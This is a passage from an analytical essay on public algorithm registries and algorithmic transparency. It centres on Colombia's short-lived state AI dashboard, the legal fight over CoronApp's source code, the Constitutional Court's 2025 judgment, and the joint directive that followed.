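Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the cities with well-known early registries, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised their potential in 2020. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in an article, warning that enthusiasts were romanticising what a register can do to govern AI, and that registers could make cities' use of AI seem normal. They argued that admirers credit voluntary databases with functions that do not address the most pressing problems of urban AI, and that registers of public algorithms draw attention away from privately owned systems that use public information.

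The charge of romanticising is well supported. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena found four systems in Amsterdam's own registry and 41 from the city in the national one. Only two appeared in both, so the city's celebrated registry covered four of at least 43 systems.

It is harder to show that registries normalise AI, because that would require evidence that governments adopt systems more readily, or face fewer objections, when a registry exists. There are some hints that this happens. GobLab and the European Commission both set out to encourage the use of new technology, and the Melipilla introduction is an example of a registry helping to spread it. A member of the British team told Arriagada and Garrido that people like to know the information is available even if they never read it, because they trust experts to raise the alarm. The team sees this as a benefit, but the reassurance is false if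 no experts read the information either.

GobLab's director, María Paz Hermosilla, and her colleague Lapostol raised a more practical doubt in 2022, arguing that disclosing information is not enough unless the information is relevant. The team has designed a separate transparency sheet for public bodies, which it hopes will allow a fuller evaluation than the registry can.

Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena report finding something similar in Colombia to what Cath and Jansen describe, and do not try to refute them. They think the Colombian state practises performative transparency. They defend registries on the grounds that they may still make more information available and help with explainability and accountability, and they call for research into whether this happens. They therefore concede a good deal about existing registries. Arriagada and Garrido are less consistent. They conclude in their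 case studies that the three registries promote meaningful transparency, but say in their recommendations that very few registries do. The second judgment fits the evidence better.

Cath and Jansen direct much of their criticism at voluntary registries, so the compulsory disclosure that Gutiérrez wants would address part of it. A law could require Amsterdam to list all its systems, but the American inventories, which are mandatory and less detailed, show that a mandate does not guarantee useful entries.

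## Colombian cases and the state of the law

Colombia's dashboard of state AI projects also had a legal mandate, a 2022 decree on digital government, but by May 2023 the public could no longer open it. Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez studied the dashboard and two other national registries as examples of proactive disclosure, and compared them with three cases of reactive disclosure. One of those cases, over the government's COVID-19 app, CoronApp, went to the Constitutional Court and led to new transparency rules for the whole state.

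### Three official registries

The president's administrative department, DAPRE, set up the dashboard in 2022 to monitor how public bodies followed its Ethical Framework for AI, a set of non-binding recommendations. Each body entered its own data using a 37-page manual. The records listed each system's functions, techniques, hardware, target population, main difficulties and the person in charge. They also gave its cost and source of funding, which the Los Andes team later could not find for most Colombian systems. But public bodies registered only six systems in more than a year.

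Early in 2023, President Gustavo Petro's government abolished the advisory office that supported this work, and in May the data became inaccessible. A former DAPRE official, speaking anonymously, told Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez that the government had not renewed its licence for Power BI, the Microsoft service that displayed the records. The official is the only source for this explanation, but it is consistent with the closure of the office. Even without the licence, the government could have kept the six records public by posting a small spreadsheet on its existing open-data portal.

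| Registry | Publisher | Systems | Examples of the information given | Online in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of the Ethical Framework | DAPRE | 6 | Functions, techniques, cost, funding, difficulties, person in charge | No |
| Open-data listing | Ministry of Information Technologies | 16 | Function, sector, type of data, expected impact | Yes |
| "AI-based innovation exercises" | Ministry of Information Technologies | 6 | Objective, problem addressed, results, beneficiaries | Yes |

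The three registries had 28 records between them, and some systems appeared more than once.

### Performance or lack of capacity

Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena call the Colombian state's practice performative transparency, meaning disclosure for show. The ministry's page of "innovation exercises" fits this description well because it presents each system as a solution to a problem and lists who benefits, but has no fields for costs, data or complaints. The open-data listing has a field for a system's expected impact, which is of little use for judging its actual impact.

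The charge fits the dashboard less well, because a government concerned only with its image would be unlikely to ask public bodies to describe their difficulties and give the name and email address of a responsible official. Lack of capacity is a better explanation here, because the form was long, the supporting office closed, and nobody kept the display running.

But limited capacity doesn't fully explain the short listing. The state's own 2021 survey had already identified 233 bodies that reported using AI or robotic process automation, and adding rows to a 16-row listing takes little work. The government probably had the means to do better and gave the task a low priority. Officials may have wanted to look innovative, but they could have given the task a low priority without that motive. The charge is therefore more convincing as a description of what the public received than as an explanation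 of officials' motives.

Lack of capacity is an even weaker explanation when a citizen asks for a particular document that the public body already has, as happened with CoronApp.

### The request for CoronApp's code

CoronApp let people report symptoms and used location data and Bluetooth to trace contacts. Downloading it was voluntary in principle, but for some months the government required certain workers to use it to report their own and their families' health. By December 2020 it had 13.5 million downloads and 3.8 million active users.

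On 6 August 2020 Juan Carlos Upegui Mejía, a researcher at a human rights organization, asked the National Digital Agency for the application's source code and the record of changes to it. The agency refused in October, saying that releasing them could compromise users' personal information and that the application was unfinished. Upegui appealed, pointing out that he had not asked for anyone's data. The agency confirmed its refusal in November and added that the National Institute of Health held the copyright.

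In December he filed a *tutela*, a fast court action that protects fundamental rights. A Bogotá administrative judge ruled against him in January 2021, reasoning that the risks were a technical matter on which the state should act with the greatest caution. The Administrative Tribunal of Cundinamarca upheld the decision in February. The tribunal's technical staff had advised that the code contained no personal data, but that publishing it might expose unknown flaws and "perhaps" lead someone to the data.

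The Constitutional Court selected the case for review in June 2021. Its *Sentencia T-067/25*, decided on 26 February 2025, overturned both rulings. By then four and a half years had passed since the request, and the government had renamed the application and then withdrawn it. Upegui had wanted the public to be able to check the application while people were using it, but the judgment came too late for that.

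### Why the agency lost

Colombia's 2014 transparency law puts the burden of proof on the body that wants to keep information secret. The body must cite an exception listed in the law and prove that disclosure would cause present, probable and specific harm that would outweigh the public interest in the information.

The Court dismissed two of the agency's grounds, copyright and public health, without weighing the harm. The law's exceptions do not include copyright, and no legal provision made the code of such an application secret for public health reasons. On the remaining ground, personal data, the Court found that code is separate from users' records and that a criminal can build a fake copy of an application without its code. The agency had told the Court in 2022 that developers could protect the data even if the code were public. The Court also cited a European study of 27 national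 contact-tracing applications, 25 of which were open source.

The lack of a finished version also did not justify withholding the code. Several experts told the Court that software never reaches a final state, so waiting for one would have let the agency keep the code secret for as long as it liked.

The security argument was stronger than this summary suggests. The agency had admitted in 2020 that the application still had exploitable vulnerabilities, and the Universidad Nacional told the Court that 84% of the code repositories examined in 2020 research had at least one vulnerability. The Court replied that such flaws come from poor security rather than from publication, and that outside readers can help find them. The Court was right about who is to blame, but its answer is less reassuring for people using a live application with known flaws. The agency could easily have defended a short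 delay to repair them. It lost because it offered no date and no evidence of a specific danger, and did not consider releasing an edited version.

The judgment goes further on intellectual property than Gutiérrez does in his OpenGlobalRights essay, where he accepts that proprietary algorithms stay secret. Under the Court's reasoning, copyright alone does not justify withholding code from a citizen, although the owner can still sue over misuse. The two positions are closer on a supplier's trade secrets, which the law protects. The state owned CoronApp, so the Court did not have to decide how much a private company could keep secret.

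The Court also did not create a general right to all public code, so judges must still examine each refusal. Where full release would do real harm, they can consider an edited version, a written explanation, conditional access or a third-party audit. Colombia's election software illustrates a weakness of conditional access. In 2023 the electoral authority required parties, observers and oversight bodies to accept confidentiality clauses before they could see the vote-counting code. Inspectors bound by such clauses may be able to satisfy themselves about the code, but they can tell voters little about what they found.

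The judgment does not name Gutiérrez among those who submitted opinions, but the Court twice cites his article with Castellanos-Sánchez, for the number of automated decision-making (ADM) systems in Colombia and as one of several sources for its definition of algorithmic transparency. Like the article, the judgment distinguishes between perfect and meaningful transparency. The Court requires more for accessibility than Gutiérrez does in his slides, because it says outsiders must be able to audit or inspect a system, not just read published information about it.

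### What code shows and what a record shows

Upegui compared source code to the written protocol a clerk follows to handle a case. For CoronApp, a programmer could read the code to see which permissions the application requested, what it collected, where it sent the information and what made it issue an alert. The revision history would show when any of this changed. A registry record would contain at most the government's description of these things, so somebody who suspected that the application collected more than the government admitted would need the code to check.

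But the code would not show why the government chose an application, how much it cost or whether it slowed the epidemic. It would show data leaving the phone, but not what officials did with the data. A good registry record could cover all of these points in words that a user without technical training could understand. People would also learn from it that the system existed. Upegui knew what to ask for because millions of people had CoronApp on their phones, but the public has no similar way to notice an algorithm used inside a ministry.

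A system's code and a record of its purpose do not always show how officials use its results. From 2020 the Colombian Institute of Family Welfare used a system called BETTO to rank organizations that applied to run its early childhood services. Associations of community mothers, who had long provided such care, protested in 2021 that the process was opaque and favoured outsiders. In La Guajira, BETTO ranked one local association first, but the institute gave the contract to the foundation ranked fourth, saying that the association lacked experience. The association needed to know how often officials departed from the ranking and why, which no registry in the GPAI study disclosed.

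The institute stopped using BETTO in November 2023, after an internal audit found that people could frequently modify the system and that its selections did not match the institute's quality criteria. According to Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez, the protests seem to have contributed to the audit. If so, public pressure achieved more here than any disclosure instrument, though only after about three years of use.

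### From the judgment to a directive

The Court ordered the Ministry of Health, which by then held the rights to CoronApp, to give Upegui the code and its full history within 15 working days. The ministry also had to tell him whether any current application used an updated version. The ministry and the two other defendants had to secure users' personal data before the release. The fourth order gave the National Digital Agency and two oversight bodies six months from notification to issue guidelines on algorithmic transparency for the whole state.

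The two oversight bodies were the inspector general's office (Procuraduría General de la Nación), which can discipline public officials, and the ombudsman's office (Defensoría del Pueblo). The ombudsman had supported Upegui in the case, while the inspector general had defended the refusal, arguing that congressional debates and an external audit already provided oversight. On 30 September 2025 they jointly issued *Directiva Conjunta No. 007* (2025), with technical support from the agency that had refused the request. The directive carried out the fourth order, but it does not show that the ministry obeyed the second by handing over the code.

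The directive applies to public bodies in every branch and at every level of the state. It also covers political parties and private companies that provide public services, though it covers the companies only for information about those services. Its definition of ADM systems is broad enough to include those that follow fixed rules, and it describes both chatbots that follow fixed rules and those that don't. It excludes software that only stores or processes data, and systems for payments or administrative planning. The rules would presumably cover a program that decides who receives a subsidy but not one that only pays it. Officials could exploit this distinction by describing a decision system as a management tool.

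Gutiérrez's work directly influenced the directive, which takes its definitions of proactive and reactive transparency from the Spanish edition of the GPAI report. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, public bodies' main duties are to publish information about the algorithmic systems they use and to answer requests about source code with either the code or an explanation of it. Their contractors must also follow the directive. One of its stated aims is to determine when a body must analyse a system's impact before using it.

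Letting agencies choose between releasing code and providing an explanation could weaken the rule, because they would seldom release the code. Upegui, for example, would have received a description of CoronApp written by the people he wanted to check. The judgment supports a stricter reading because it requires authorities to choose the measure that gives the most access without disproportionately harming other rights.

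In August 2025 the digital rights foundation Karisma, which had backed Upegui in court, commented that the draft was complete and responsive to the Court's order, and that it could help promote human rights when the state buys and uses ADM systems (Karisma, 2025). It also acknowledged that a directive has limited legal force. According to the draft itself, a directive binds the public administration but does not directly create rights or obligations as an individual administrative act does. A citizen whose request fails would therefore do best to rely on the transparency law and the Court's judgment.

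### How close this comes to what Gutiérrez wants

The directive is much closer to the binding rules Gutiérrez wants than Chile's voluntary recommendations are. It also helps with enforcement, which his essay does not resolve. The transparency law makes the inspector general and the ombudsman, both outside the executive, responsible for overseeing compliance. The presidency, by contrast, ran the dashboard itself and could let it lapse.

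Gutiérrez and Castellanos-Sánchez had already identified two instruments that expressly required algorithmic transparency, the 2022 decree and a 2021 presidential directive. The Court nevertheless wrote that Colombia had no binding national regulation on the use of these tools and the resulting duties of transparency. It may have overlooked the two instruments or thought they did not count, but either way they had done little to make public bodies disclose their systems.

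Requiring each body to publish information also does not create a single public registry. As with the web pages that Chile's Council recommends, someone would have to collect the information before a journalist could compare benefits systems across the country.

Elsewhere in Latin America, much of the activity is still in legislatures. The Los Andes project's database of AI regulation held 572 instruments from 20 countries in mid-2025, most of them national bills awaiting a vote, and more than 700 by 2026. The total reflects legislators' interest in AI but is a poor measure of disclosure, since pending bills do not require ministries to publish anything and a law on AI need not create a registry.

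According to the Court, Uruguay requires public programmes that use ADM systems to assess their algorithmic impact before the systems begin operating, and makes the assessments freely available. These assessments could provide some of the information missing from registries, notably the risks that officials foresaw, but they cannot include the number of mistakes a system made after launch because they are completed beforehand.

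From Gutiérrez's point of view, bills that cover only AI are also limited because a registry law with a narrow definition of AI could leave out systems that follow fixed rules, or encourage a ministry to argue that its software is too simple to count. Colombia's directive avoids this problem by starting from the decision that the software supports or replaces.
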